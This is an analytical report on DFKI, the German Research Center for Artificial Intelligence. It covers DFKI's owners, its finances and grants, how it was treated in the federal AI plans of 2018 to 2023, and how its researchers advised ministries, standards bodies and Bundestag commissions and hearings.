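# DFKI's role in German national AI strategy and government advisory bodies

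## What DFKI is and who makes German AI policy

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI, from its German initials) is a non-profit research company whose shareholders come from both industry and the public sector. It dates from 1988 and is a GmbH, a German limited company, with its head office in Kaiserslautern in the south-west. Its researchers work on robotics, language technology, computer vision and factory software, mostly for practical use. DFKI has long been close to government. It appears in federal AI plans, ministries fund its projects, and its professors advise ministers and members of parliament. It is harder to say whether that closeness amounts to influence over policy, which depends first on what sort of organisation DFKI is and who in Germany decides about AI.

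*How AI orients to the real world*, the August 2026 issue of DFKI's magazine, lists sites in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Osnabrück, Oldenburg and Darmstadt, laboratories in Berlin and Lübeck, and a branch office in Trier. Darmstadt started as a laboratory in 2022 and has since become a permanent site. According to DFKI's *Company Profile*, about 960 researchers and administrators and 600 graduate students work on more than 560 projects. DFKI is organized into 29 research departments and a number of internal "competence centers", which are separate from the national network of AI competence centres that DFKI belongs to.

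DFKI's total output fell slightly in 2025, from €96.2 million to €93.8 million, even though its sales rose from €88.2 million to €119.6 million, according to its annual accounts (*Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*). Most of the rise in sales comes from the way DFKI accounts for long projects. It counts the work as unfinished stock until a project is completed, then records the whole sum as a sale. Many projects closed in 2025, reducing the stock of unfinished work by €25.8 million, and total output is sales minus that reduction. Staff costs fell from €75.5 million to €72.1 million, and the year ended with a surplus of about €48,000. The company has grown considerably over a longer period. DFKI (2022) put its "financial volume" at €56.6 million in 2019 and an estimated €82.8 million in 2022.

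### Owners, board and management

DFKI's supervisory board appoints its chief executive. The board has 38 members, and DFKI publishes the name of the company or institution that sent each of them. Twenty-seven come from companies:

- vehicles and parts: BMW, Volkswagen, Daimler Truck, Bosch and ZF Friedrichshafen
- American chip and internet firms: Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel
- software and consulting: SAP, SAG ARIS, Empolis, Cerence and Accenture
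- farm machinery: CLAAS and Deere
- other businesses: Airbus, Deutsche Telekom, Munich Re, the retail group Schwarz, Sartorius Ventures, Harting, ROSEN, Ricoh, the energy company VSE, the trade-fair company Deutsche Messe, and KIBG

The public side holds the other eleven seats. The federal research ministry has one, and the states of Rhineland-Palatinate, Saarland, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Hesse have one each. Four go to universities (Kaiserslautern-Landau, Saarland, Bremen and the Technical University of Darmstadt) and the last to the Fraunhofer Society, a large German organisation for applied research.

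This list is the closest public guide to DFKI's owners, but it lists seats without giving shareholdings. Some seats are clearly linked to a shareholder. For example, DFKI (2025) described Oscar-Werner Reif as representing "DFKI shareholder Sartorius". A ministry's seat is not in itself evidence that it holds a share. DFKI's capital totals only €2.08 million, and the company itself held €364,000 of that at the end of 2025.

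Reif has chaired the board since 20 November 2025, for a three-year term. His deputy, Lutz Rumkorf, comes from the science ministry of Rhineland-Palatinate. The previous pair followed the same pattern, with Ferri Abolhassan of Deutsche Telekom as chair and Elena Yorgova-Ramanauskas, a state secretary in Saarland's economics ministry, as deputy. Industry has enough members to outvote the public members easily, but this is only weak evidence of who has more influence, since some of the public members also provide a large part of DFKI's funding.

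Two managing directors run the company. Antonio Krüger, a computer scientist at Saarland University who works on human-machine interaction, is chief executive, and Helmut Ditzer has managed its finances since May 2021. Wolfgang Wahlster, Krüger's best-known predecessor, promoted the founding of DFKI in the 1980s and chaired its executive board from 1997 to 2019 (Saarland University, 2025). Jana Koehler, a former DFKI researcher who had become a professor in Lucerne, succeeded him on 1 February 2019 after an international search that had begun in 2017. On 7 November 2019 the supervisory board appointed Krüger and ended Koehler's appointment by mutual agreement. She said that the post had left her too little time for science, and she moved to a new research department in Saarbrücken.

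For more than two decades, Wahlster was the person who represented DFKI in meetings with ministers. When he stepped down, he took the title of Chief Executive Advisor and went on advising DFKI's management. DFKI still gave him that title in July 2025.

### Living on project money

German research bodies get public money in two ways. Institutional funding supports the organisation itself year after year, and pays for its buildings, permanent staff and research it starts on its own initiative. Project funding pays for a specific piece of research for a limited time, and the organisation has to apply for it.

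Suppose two institutes each spend €10 million a year. One gets €7 million from the state every January and earns the rest. The other relies entirely on grants, most of which run out after three years. If no new application succeeds for a year, the first can keep most of its people, but the second has to start letting them go as its old grants end.

The institutes of the Max Planck Society, which do basic research, are close to the first case because the federal government and the states supply most of the society's budget as institutional funding, in equal shares. Fraunhofer institutes are a mixture. The society passes on base funding from the federal government and the states, and each institute earns the rest from companies and public projects. For example, Fraunhofer IIS, a large institute for integrated circuits, covered 58 percent of its running expenses in 2025 with money from business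 and 24 percent with public project funds, according to its *Facts and figures* (2026). The remaining 18 percent came from base funding and various other revenue. Fraunhofer IIS earns an unusually large share from industry; for Fraunhofer as a whole, base funding is nearer a third.

DFKI says in its lobby register entry that it has no base funding. Organisations that lobby the Bundestag (the federal parliament) or the federal government must declare their staff, spending and public grants in this public register. DFKI also calls itself the largest independent AI research centre in the world in the entry, the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), but doesn't say how it measures size or whom it is independent of. It lists every public grant-giver that paid it more than €10,000 in 2025. It reports the amounts in narrow ranges, so the figures below are rounded.

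| Public funder | Grants to DFKI in 2025, € million | Seat on the supervisory board |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research ministry | 25.5 | yes |
| Federal economics ministry | 9.1 | no |
| Seven other federal ministries | 8.5 | no |
| European Commission | 8.6 | no |
| Lower Saxony | 5.4 | yes |
| Saarland | 3.2 | yes |
| Rhineland-Palatinate | 3.1 | yes |
| Bremen | 2.4 | yes |
| Hesse | 1.9 | yes |
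| Schleswig-Holstein | 1.7 | no |
| Six smaller public bodies | 1.5 | no |

Together, these public grants come to about €70.9 million, equal to roughly three quarters of DFKI's total output of €93.8 million, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same things. Commercial work is the second-largest source of income. Gifts add about €350,000, nearly all of it from Intel for basic research.

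Nearly three fifths of the grant money came from bodies that also sit on DFKI's supervisory board. The research ministry, the largest single funder, has a seat, and DFKI describes the ministry in the register as the federal body that supervises it and to which it reports regularly. The economics ministry, the second-largest federal funder, has no seat, and neither does Schleswig-Holstein, which pays for the Lübeck laboratory.

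DFKI's grants from the states are somewhat closer to base funding than the phrase "no base funding" suggests. According to the Bundestag Lobbyregister, each of the six states gave its grant on the basis of a project application, so the grants are formally project funding. But their stated purposes are very broad, such as promoting AI research at the Bremen or Saarbrücken site. Such a grant leaves a centre far more freedom than one for, say, a three-year study of harvesting robots, and a state that renewed it every year would be providing something close to base funding. One year's entry does not show how regularly the states do so. By contrast, DFKI describes its grants from the federal research ministry as individual awards on individual applications, under the ministry's standard terms.

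At the end of 2025, DFKI had €6.4 million in cash and bank balances, equal to about one month's staff costs. Its equity of €30.7 million was less than the book value of its land and buildings. A company in that position needs a steady flow of new grants, so it has good reason to care which subjects the ministries put out to tender and to avoid annoying them.

### Who decides

Several ministries make German AI policy. The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour jointly developed the federal AI Strategy, the government's general plan for AI. The cabinet adopted it in November 2018 and updated it in December 2020. The research ministry alone issued the AI Action Plan of 2023, as its contribution to carrying the strategy forward. Both plans mention DFKI.

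Neither plan is a law, and neither allocates any money by itself. A ministry must first get funding into the government's draft budget, and the Bundestag, which can raise, cut or remove that funding, must then pass the budget for the year. The ministry then usually publishes a call for proposals, and institutes apply. DFKI has a formal role only at this late stage, as one applicant among others.

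The federal states also have a say in AI policy. The German constitution makes them responsible for universities and allows them to fund research jointly with the federal government where it matters beyond one region. A host state, meaning one where a research centre has sites and which shares its funding, has its own budget, parliament and reasons for wanting an AI centre. On the first anniversary of DFKI's permanent Darmstadt site, Hesse's science minister, Timon Gremmels, praised it as part of an "active AI ecosystem" in the state. Saarland and Rhineland-Palatinate have had a similar interest for much longer.

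In May 2025 the new federal government under Friedrich Merz changed the names and duties of several ministries, which makes documents from before and after that date harder to compare. The Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) passed education to the family ministry, took over space policy from the economics ministry, and became the Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR). Its minister, Dorothee Bär, attended the signing in June 2026 of an agreement between DFKI and the French computer science institute Inria for a joint AI centre. The economics ministry, known as BMWi when the strategy appeared and as BMWK from late 2021, lost climate policy to the environment ministry and is now the Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy (BMWE). The labour ministry (BMAS) kept its name.

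The government also created a ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation, which took over most digital policy, including drafting the German law that implements the European Union's AI Act. The ministry that funds most AI research is therefore not the obvious one to approach about changing how Germany regulates AI, and may never have been. DFKI's 2025 list of public funders does not include the digital ministry.

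### Four kinds of contact

DFKI is connected to all these bodies in four ways: plans name it, public bodies fund it, its people advise, and it lobbies. People who write about the centre tend to treat all four as the same kind of influence.

When a federal plan names DFKI, the ministries thought it important enough to mention or found it a convenient example. The mention alone is not evidence that DFKI asked to be included, and it may not come with funding.

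A grant shows that DFKI's application succeeded. It also makes DFKI depend on the ministry more than the ministry depends on DFKI. Funding would suggest that DFKI influenced the government only if DFKI had helped to shape the programme that provided the money.

Advisers get access to decision-makers, sometimes for an afternoon and sometimes for years. But governments and parliaments hear many experts at once and often choose ones who already agree with them, so a seat on a council is weak evidence of influence unless someone can trace a recommendation from the adviser to a decision.

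Lobbying is the one form of contact with policymakers that openly aims at influence. An entry in the lobby register lists an organisation's lobbying staff and spending and the bills it wants to change. This shows that the organisation tried to influence policy and roughly how much effort it made, but not whether it succeeded.

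## What the federal AI plans promised DFKI and what it received

Section 3.1 of the 2018 AI Strategy, on research, has a paragraph about DFKI after the government's main promise on research structures. The government promised to expand the existing AI centres, set up new ones and link them in "a national network of at least twelve centres and application hubs". The hubs would help companies in particular industries turn research results into products. The government rejected a single national centre because German AI researchers, and the firms that could use their work, are spread across the country.

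In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), the German Federal Government said DFKI would have "a special role" in this network. It praised DFKI's reputation abroad, its patents and its more than 70 spin-off companies, and called it the world's largest research institute dedicated to AI, without saying how it measured size. The ranking could change depending on whether it used staff, budget or publications, and on whether it counted company laboratories. Three years later, in a statement that DFKI published, then research minister Anja Karliczek more modestly described it as one of Germany's leading application-oriented AI institutes, with more than 600 highly qualified scientists.

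In the paragraph, the government promised DFKI no specific sum. Its one concrete commitment there was to start negotiating "without delay" with the shareholders about DFKI's ownership, with the aim of developing the public-private partnership and making its structure fit for the future. It did not explain what was wrong with the existing structure. In the same section, it also said it would seek a long-term funding agreement with the states for AI centres in general and appoint an advisory council with international members to evaluate them.

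### Three billion euros, then five

The government planned to spend about €3 billion on the strategy by 2025, part of it from a general rise in research spending that it was planning anyway. It expected business, research organisations and the states to add at least as much again.

The Greens, then in opposition, complained in parliamentary questions that it was unclear how and where the government would invest the money. The federal government's reply (Bundesregierung 2019) largely confirmed this. The 2019 budget contained a central fund of €50 million for that year and permission to commit €450 million for later years, but the ministries could use neither until they had agreed on a joint plan. The government could not yet divide the €3 billion by year, or say how much would pay for new work and how much for existing programmes. It also acknowledged that it had not agreed the strategy with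 the states, although it needed them to help fund the centres.

A year after the strategy, in its progress report *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie*, the federal government made a more definite promise to double funding for the existing centres, including DFKI, by 2022. An advisory board with international members had endorsed the centres' expansion plans. The government gave no starting figure, so the promise is hard to check. By DFKI's own figures, its total financial volume rose by about 46 percent between 2019 and 2022, though the 2022 figure was an estimate. That total includes European and company money, so the ministry's part could have doubled even though the total did not.

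In June 2020 the governing coalition added €2 billion for AI to its pandemic stimulus package, which raised the planned total to €5 billion by 2025. In its December update to the strategy, the German Federal Government (2020) promised permanent funding to the five university centres, provided they passed a scientific evaluation. The update lists DFKI as the sixth centre in the network but does not make it the same promise. The passage on research centres no longer mentions a special role for DFKI.

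### Permanent funding for the university centres

Federal and state ministers had settled the terms for the five centres a month earlier in the Joint Science Conference (GWK), where they decide on research they fund together. According to the GWK's *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), an AI competence centre is an alliance of parts of one or more universities, led by one university. Research institutes outside the universities can join as partners. DFKI does not fit this definition because no university runs it. The research ministry uses the term more loosely and counts DFKI as the sixth AI competence centre.

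The five university centres are:

- **BIFOLD**, at the Technical University of Berlin with the Charité hospital as a partner, which works on the foundations of machine learning and the management of very large data sets
- **Lamarr Institute**, run by the universities of Dortmund and Bonn and two Fraunhofer institutes, which combines machine learning with expert knowledge and context
- **MCML**, a joint centre of Munich's two large universities for machine learning, including computer vision and language processing
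- **ScaDS.AI**, at the universities of Dresden and Leipzig, for AI and data analysis in science and business
- **Tübingen AI Center**, run by the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which studies robust machine learning and causal inference

All five centres grew out of calls for proposals from the research ministry. DLR Projektträger, an agency that manages research programmes for the ministry, traces ScaDS.AI and one of BIFOLD's two predecessors to a 2013 call for big-data centres. The other centres, and BIFOLD's second predecessor, began with a 2017 call on machine learning. All of them were temporary projects.

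The agreement gave the five centres institutional funding instead. The federal government and the host state each pay half. The federal half is capped at between €7.5 million and €12.5 million a year, depending on the centre, and at €50 million a year for all five. With the states' half, the centres can receive up to €100 million a year. The GWK had planned to start in January 2022, but the switch came on 1 July 2022, according to idw, a German press-release service for research organisations.

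Permanent funding lets a university make permanent appointments. DFKI reported after a meeting of the network that by October 2023 the five centres had filled three new professorships and were recruiting for 17 more. Some centres also have large private backers. According to idw's 2022 overview, *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*, the Tübingen directors expected to benefit from a €100 million donation by the Hector foundation for a neighbouring institute. Private money is therefore common enough in the network, but DFKI is unusual in having companies as shareholders.

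The GWK dealt with DFKI in a single sentence, saying that work on its further development was going ahead in parallel.

### DFKI's €22 million a year

That work produced a joint declaration of intent in October 2021. The research ministry and seven states (Berlin, Bremen, Hesse, Lower Saxony, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saarland and Schleswig-Holstein) said they would give DFKI an additional €22 million a year, half of it from the federal government. Karliczek said that this put DFKI on a "solid, sustainable footing" and that it was now the private shareholders' turn to raise their contribution.

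Her appeal is the clearest public evidence of the shareholder talks promised in 2018, and it suggests that three years of negotiation had not yet brought in as much private money as she wanted. It is less clear how the shareholders responded. DFKI's small share capital and the modest gifts it received give no evidence of a large new contribution, though shareholders may have paid more through research contracts.

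DFKI had to pass an evaluation before it could receive the public money as planned. The ministry appointed an international commission to examine DFKI's research departments and their results over the previous seven years. The commission received a detailed report and spent a full day on site, where more than 100 DFKI scientists presented their work and demonstrated AI systems. DFKI announced a positive result that December in a press release distributed by idw (2022). Mario Brandenburg, a parliamentary state secretary at the ministry, said that the commission saw "great potential for expansion" and had made 13 recommendations. This favourable summary comes from DFKI and the ministry, its largest funder. The release does not list the recommendations, so an outsider cannot tell how much the commission wanted to change.

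According to the same release, DFKI would get up to €11 million a year from the ministry for the next seven years and the same amount from the host states. The maximum of €22 million a year would equal about 29 percent of DFKI's 2021 funding volume of €76.3 million and add up to €154 million over the seven years. DFKI had called the sum "additional" in 2021, but its description no longer includes that word. If the ministry had cut its other grants to DFKI at the same time, the net gain would have been smaller.

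| | Five university centres | DFKI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Federal–state agreement, November 2020 | Declaration of intent, October 2021 |
| Kind of money | Institutional funding | Funds tied to projects |
| Duration | Permanent, since July 2022 | Seven years, after the 2022 evaluation |
| Federal share per year | Up to €50 million in all | Up to €11 million |
| State share per year | Same amount; one host state per centre | Same amount; seven states together |

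DFKI got about as much money as a typical university centre, since the five centres average at most €20 million each. The money matters less to DFKI because it is much bigger. In 2022 about 1,480 people worked at DFKI, many of them students, while BIFOLD had just over 70 scientists. DFKI still had to raise most of its income elsewhere.

The conditions are looser than "tied to projects" implies. The projects must be basic research with possible applications in mind, but DFKI said it would use the money for research "beyond the projects acquired in competitive procedures". DFKI could use it to pursue its own longer-term interests, such as wearable AI, robots that work unattended for long periods, and hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules. The money is the closest DFKI has to institutional funding, although it has an end date and the ministry can still tie it to particular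 projects.

### Why DFKI got a separate deal

The most likely reason is that DFKI is a company, while the GWK's agreement covers centres led by a university. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ministers wrote the definition and could have made it wider.

There were practical reasons not to fund DFKI permanently. Permanent funding would have committed taxpayers indefinitely to a company whose owners include large corporations, just when the minister wanted those owners to pay more. A fixed term lets the government raise the matter again. DFKI gives this explanation some support, saying that the terms take into account that it is the only institution in the group with industrial funding.

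Funding DFKI was also more complicated because seven governments had to share the cost, whereas each university centre has one host state. DFKI's case was less urgent too, since it had existed for three decades and had hundreds of other projects, while the five centres depended on temporary federal grants.

Eleven of Germany's sixteen states joined at least one of the two agreements, and Berlin joined both. This spread money widely, as the strategy had intended, and gave many state governments a reason to defend the arrangement.

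DFKI and the university centres cooperate mainly as a research network. At the October 2023 meeting, which BIFOLD hosted in Berlin, scientists from all six centres presented results. DFKI staff chaired sessions on Earth observation and on bias and equal opportunities, and a DFKI team demonstrated a method for keeping workers safe in factories that often rearrange their machines. DFKI and the universities divide the work because universities appoint professors and train students, while DFKI's strength is working with companies. Such a meeting helps scientists make contacts, but it is weak evidence that the centres plan their research together.

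The network also grew more slowly than the government had hoped in 2018. Five years later, the ministry's map of AI competence centres showed the same six. The ministry was funding four AI service centres as well, which give researchers and companies access to computing power. Counting those as hubs brings the total to ten, though hubs funded by other ministries could raise it to twelve or more.

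### The AI Action Plan of 2023

Bettina Stark-Watzinger, who succeeded Karliczek as research minister, presented a summary of the ministry's (BMBF) AI Action Plan in August 2023, and the full text followed in November. ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, and Stark-Watzinger wanted a faster response than a new government-wide strategy would allow. In the foreword, she cited the founding of DFKI more than 35 years earlier to show how long the ministry had supported AI. DFKI also appears on the map of the existing network of six centres, but neither mention offers it anything new.

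The ministry budgeted €61 million a year for the centres. That equals the €50 million ceiling for the five university centres plus DFKI's €11 million, so the plan seems to repeat funding the government had already promised. The ministry wanted the centres to become Europe's leading AI research institutions and Germany to overtake Britain in AI publications.

In the plan, the ministry set a goal of making hybrid AI a focus of German research. This was especially close to DFKI's own agenda, since DFKI's Antonio Krüger had described such systems in 2022 as the core of its work. DFKI may have influenced the goal, but the ministry could also have taken it from the Lamarr Institute, which was promoting a similar idea, or from the many researchers who hoped at the time that hybrid methods would correct the errors of language models.

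The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), by then in opposition, sent the government a long list of questions about the plan. They asked why Stark-Watzinger had announced over €1.6 billion for AI during the parliamentary term when the measures in the summary came to just under €1.2 billion. The government replied in *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023) that the larger sum combined money already spent since the term began, money committed to current projects, and provisional amounts in the draft 2024 budget. All of it depended on the availability of funds, and the government could give no details for 2025.

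According to the plan, the ministry's yearly AI budget had grown more than twentyfold since 2017, from €17.4 million to a planned €427.2 million in 2023. Some of the later growth, however, came from a change in counting. In response to the questions, the federal government explained that the ministry used to count only its share of the extra money for the AI Strategy, but for the Action Plan it also counted other projects with a clear link to AI. The government warned that the figures for 2022 and later years were only partly comparable. Spending had still risen a great deal by 2021, when it reached €120.2 million.

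Similarly, when the CDU/CSU asked where the ministry would create the 150 additional AI professorships it had listed among its new measures, the government answered that the professorships already existed.

The strategy's total had also shrunk. The government had announced €5 billion in 2020, but by its own count it had budgeted €3.5 billion in additional AI money for the years up to 2025. The difference may partly reflect how the money was defined, because the original €3 billion included general research spending. By October 2023 the ministries had spent €1.57 billion of the €3.5 billion and committed another €1.25 billion to specific projects.

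DFKI, the sixth member of the network of AI competence centres, was still funded separately in the federal budget. The government told the CDU/CSU that the budget lines for AI competence centres pay only for the five university centres. It listed DFKI among other areas that it had topped up with AI money.

### Since the change of government in 2025

The Merz government made AI one of six key technologies in its High-Tech Agenda, a research and technology plan that the cabinet adopted in July 2025. The agenda relies on the states as well as the federal ministries. In May 2026 its website, Hightech Agenda Deutschland, gave an overview of the states' own AI measures. Brandenburg's entries included the use of AI in designing Rolls-Royce engines and support for the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computer science institute in Potsdam. DFKI therefore competes for political attention with many projects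 and institutes favoured by individual states.

DFKI still receives substantial funding from its established funders. The €11 million from the seven-year arrangement could make up at most 43 percent of the research ministry's grants to DFKI in 2025. Six host states together gave about €17.7 million that year, well above the €11 million expected from all seven. These totals include other grants, so they do not show whether DFKI received its full €22 million, but they are more than large enough to include it.

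New federal money has also gone to fields in which DFKI is active. In November 2026 the federal government agreed to fund a north German hub for AI-based underwater and shipping robots, according to idw's *Nationale Innovationsplattform für KI-basierte maritime Robotik* (2026). The announcement included a picture of DFKI's maritime test hall in Bremen, which suggests that DFKI is involved but does not indicate its share of the money.

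Unlike the university centres' funding, which has no end date, DFKI's seven-year funding runs out at the end of 2029, counting from the announcement in December 2022. The ministry and the seven states will have to decide before then whether to renew the arrangement.

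## DFKI's people as advisers to government and parliament

The politicians who decide on DFKI's funding also ask its scientists for advice. They usually invite individuals rather than the institute, and many of those invited also work for another employer, often a university. The advisory bodies they sit on cannot pass laws or award grants. These bodies differ in how long advisers serve and how close they get to decisions.

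### Advising ministries

The research ministry set up an expert network called Plattform Lernende Systeme (Learning Systems Platform) in 2017, after a government expert forum on autonomous systems proposed one that March. About 200 experts from universities, companies and associations write papers on AI in its working groups, and the academy acatech runs its office. Wolfgang Wahlster sat on the steering committee, which the research minister and acatech's president co-chair. Elsa Kirchner, a roboticist at DFKI in Bremen and the University of Duisburg-Essen, has co-chaired the working group on learning robots.

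The platform can recommend research programmes but can't commit the ministry to funding them. Its main value to DFKI was probably Wahlster's regular contact with the minister whose department is DFKI's largest funder. Rival institutes and large companies had seats on the same committee, so they had this access too.

Wahlster had more power in the work on AI standards. In 2019, Germany's two main standards bodies, DIN and DKE, began drafting a roadmap for AI standards with the economics ministry, and Wahlster chaired the steering group. Technical standards set out how to build or test a product, and companies can usually choose whether to follow them. But the European Union often sets only general requirements in its laws and leaves the details to standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is then presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers.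 The EU's AI Act works this way, so the people who write AI standards help determine what the law requires in practice.

The first edition of the roadmap, published in November 2020, called for a basic security standard for AI, a practical way to grade AI systems by the harm they could do, and a national programme to test and certify trustworthy AI. As chair of the steering group, Wahlster had more say than an ordinary member has in a network of 200. But some 300 experts contributed to the roadmap, and the standards themselves come from committees that include companies from many countries.

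### Representing Germany

Antonio Krüger's role in the International AI Safety Report is the clearest case of the German government choosing someone from DFKI to represent it. The British government started the report in 2023 to assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The final version of the first edition appeared on 29 January 2025, two weeks before an international AI summit in Paris. Krüger was the German representative appointed by the federal government among the 96 experts involved, according to DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

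The report covers unreliable and biased systems, criminal misuse and the gap in AI between countries. It also covers a possible loss of human control, which the experts treated as controversial. It summarises the evidence and leaves policy to governments.

Krüger went further in DFKI's press release, where he said he considered faulty systems the greatest danger, because AI that doesn't work as intended could gradually influence society once it is part of everyday life. He suggested neurosymbolic systems as a remedy, a form of the hybrid AI at the core of DFKI's work. He also said that Germany and Europe should use their AI strategy to invest more in safety technology and promote innovation, and not rely only on regulation to limit risks.

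Krüger was expressing his own views, and they suited DFKI. The release also described DFKI's projects on safe AI, including its work on certification, which Wahlster's steering group had promoted four years earlier. Krüger may well have been right about neurosymbolic systems, and experts can be expected to believe in methods they have spent years on. But a reader could easily mistake his recommendation for the position of the international report or the German government.

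### Two seats on the Enquete Commission

Parliament heard from DFKI's scientists at much greater length. The Bundestag's Enquete Commission on AI, a study commission of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts, began meeting in September 2018. Two of the experts, Krüger and the computational linguist Aljoscha Burchardt, worked at DFKI.

The parliamentary groups nominate the experts. According to the membership lists in the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) had seven experts, the Social Democrats (SPD) four, and the other four groups two each. Krüger was one of the CDU/CSU's seven, and Burchardt was one of two for the liberal FDP, which was then in opposition. DFKI therefore had one member on the government side and one on the opposition side, although centre-right groups nominated both.

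The commission did most of its detailed work in six project groups. Krüger joined the one on health and the one on work, education and research. The latter began meeting in October 2019, a month before he became DFKI's chief executive, so he was chief executive for nearly all of that group's work.

The group finished in the summer of 2020. In its preliminary findings, published by the Bundestag that September, it recommended creating medium- and long-term funding programmes for AI in work and education, or adding money to existing ones. They were to concentrate on socially useful aims, such as:

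- remote-controlled systems that replace people in dangerous places
- better ways for people and machines to work together
- learning software for pupils with learning difficulties

The group also wanted closer cooperation between science, business, politics and civil society, and public programmes that encouraged researchers from different disciplines to apply together. It argued that basic and applied research on AI depend so heavily on each other that they are often hard to tell apart.

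Much of this suited DFKI. Krüger's field is human–machine interaction, and DFKI builds robots and works closely with companies, so it benefits when ministries value cooperation with business. But the group recommended nothing for DFKI by name, and Krüger was one of 13 full members. Another, the Munich roboticist Sami Haddadin, had just as much reason to favour research on robots. Other recommendations, such as compulsory computer science in schools and a stronger say for employees when their company introduces AI, had little to do with DFKI's business. The trade unionist Lothar Schröder, also a full member, is a more likely source of the recommendation on employees.

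Burchardt sat in the groups on the economy and on the media. According to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), the economy group discussed support for start-ups, "sandboxes" for trying out ideas quickly, ambitious "moonshot" projects and shared data spaces for companies. The media group wanted people to be able to find content from public broadcasters and other quality media on every network. According to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), it also agreed that citizens needed lasting help in dealing with digital news.

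A minority of the economy group thought that AI as such did not deserve public support and that the state should fund only AI that served the common good. Such a rule could have mattered to DFKI, which does a lot of research for ordinary industrial purposes. Members of Krüger's group disagreed about whether to classify AI systems by risk, an idea that later became central to the EU's AI Act. The preliminary summary of that group's work gives only the majority's position, because members saved their formal dissents for the final report.

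That report was more than 800 pages long. René Röspel, the SPD's spokesman on the commission, announced its publication on 28 October 2020 in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* and said that the members had sometimes argued. The report came too late to influence the original AI Strategy, which the cabinet had adopted less than two months after the commission's first meeting. In April 2020, members of parliament had pressed the government to act on the commission's recommendations immediately, so that the government would not take steps that were hard to reverse and might harm the common good. Their question, which the Bundestag (2020) published with the government's answer, shows how little power the commission had, since it could advise lawmakers but ministers were free to wait for its report or ignore it.

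During the commission's two years of meetings, Burchardt worked with Mario Brandenburg, an FDP member of parliament who was his deputy in both project groups. When the commission presented its results, Burchardt spoke on the panel about society, the state and the media, and Brandenburg gave the FDP's closing assessment, according to the Bundestag's programme for the event. Brandenburg was later the state secretary at the research ministry who passed on the evaluators' praise for DFKI in December 2022. There is no evidence that his earlier work with a DFKI researcher affected the evaluation.

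### A few minutes before a committee

Experts have far less time at a public hearing. When the Digital Committee discussed generative AI on 24 May 2023, each invited expert had five minutes for an opening statement. Each parliamentary group then had five minutes at a time for questions and answers, and chose which experts to question.

One of the eight experts was Christian Kellermann, a senior researcher at DFKI and a professor at HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences. The SPD proposed him, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023). The CDU/CSU, Green, FDP and Left groups also proposed experts, and the committee's chair added one.

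The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) records Kellermann's remarks on jobs. He contrasted the alarming studies of 2013, some of which suggested that machines could replace about half of all work, with newer ones in which gains and losses roughly balanced. He also cited an OpenAI estimate that language models would affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and half the tasks of about 20 percent. In such studies, a task counts as affected if AI could halve the time it takes. Writers, translators and public relations staff were especially exposed, while generative AI was harder to use in factory and assembly work. Unlike in earlier waves of automation, the effect was strongest among people with higher incomes.

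His main point was that nobody should rely too heavily on these numbers. Researchers take lists of tasks from job databases and compare them with what a model can do in theory. The databases leave out the setting in which people work and much of what they know from experience, including how to cope when something goes wrong. The studies also provide little evidence on whether workers and customers will accept the technology. AI models have improved greatly since then, but this objection still has some force because a better model does not fix a poor description of a job.

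In his opening statement, Kellermann asked for no money and did not promote any DFKI project. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU then brought up the studies he had described, but she put her question to Jonas Andrulis, the head of the AI company Aleph Alpha, whom her own group had invited. She asked whether AI would replace jobs or merely relieve overworked staff. Andrulis replied that Germany was short of workers and that the real danger was other countries using AI faster and better.

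DFKI had no witness at the same committee's hearing on the EU's AI Act on 26 September 2022, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022). The eight experts came from AI companies, a trade union federation, the technical inspection association TÜV, civil society groups and research. Michael Backes, the head of CISPA, a federally backed research centre for information security in Saarbrücken, presented the researchers' view. He supported clear legal rules for AI, but thought the draft defined AI so broadly that it covered a large part of software. He also warned against hindering researchers trying to make AI trustworthy.

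DFKI, which has a site in the same city, could have made much the same case. Its absence from the hearing shows that parliament can get scientific advice on AI without DFKI, even when the subject concerns the institute directly. But missing one hearing doesn't show that DFKI had no view on the law or that nobody wanted to hear it.

### Whom a DFKI expert speaks for

The day after the Enquete Commission first met, Burchardt was on a conference panel chaired by Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and spokeswoman for the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association. Kurz, who had been an expert on an earlier Enquete Commission, asked him which parliamentary group he was there for, according to the transcript in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019). Burchardt said that the FDP had proposed him but that he belonged to no party and was there as a scientist, answerable only to himself.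 Kurz agreed that the experts were formally independent.

He said he often agreed with the Greens on substance, and he mocked FDP supporters who saw no reason to digitise while their order books were full.

Burchardt's independence from DFKI was harder to establish. When another panellist, the doctoral student Karen Ullrich, called for more public money for research, he nodded vigorously. Kurz remarked that this was not very surprising from someone at an institute that specialised in winning outside funding. Burchardt did not dispute this, and said that DFKI had to compete for all the money it spent and that rules on public money stopped it from paying its staff more than comparable ministry officials. He denied that research funding should be the commission's central issue, but later said that Germany could not wait much longer to spend a great deal of money and that he would like an education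 and research budget similar to the defence budget.

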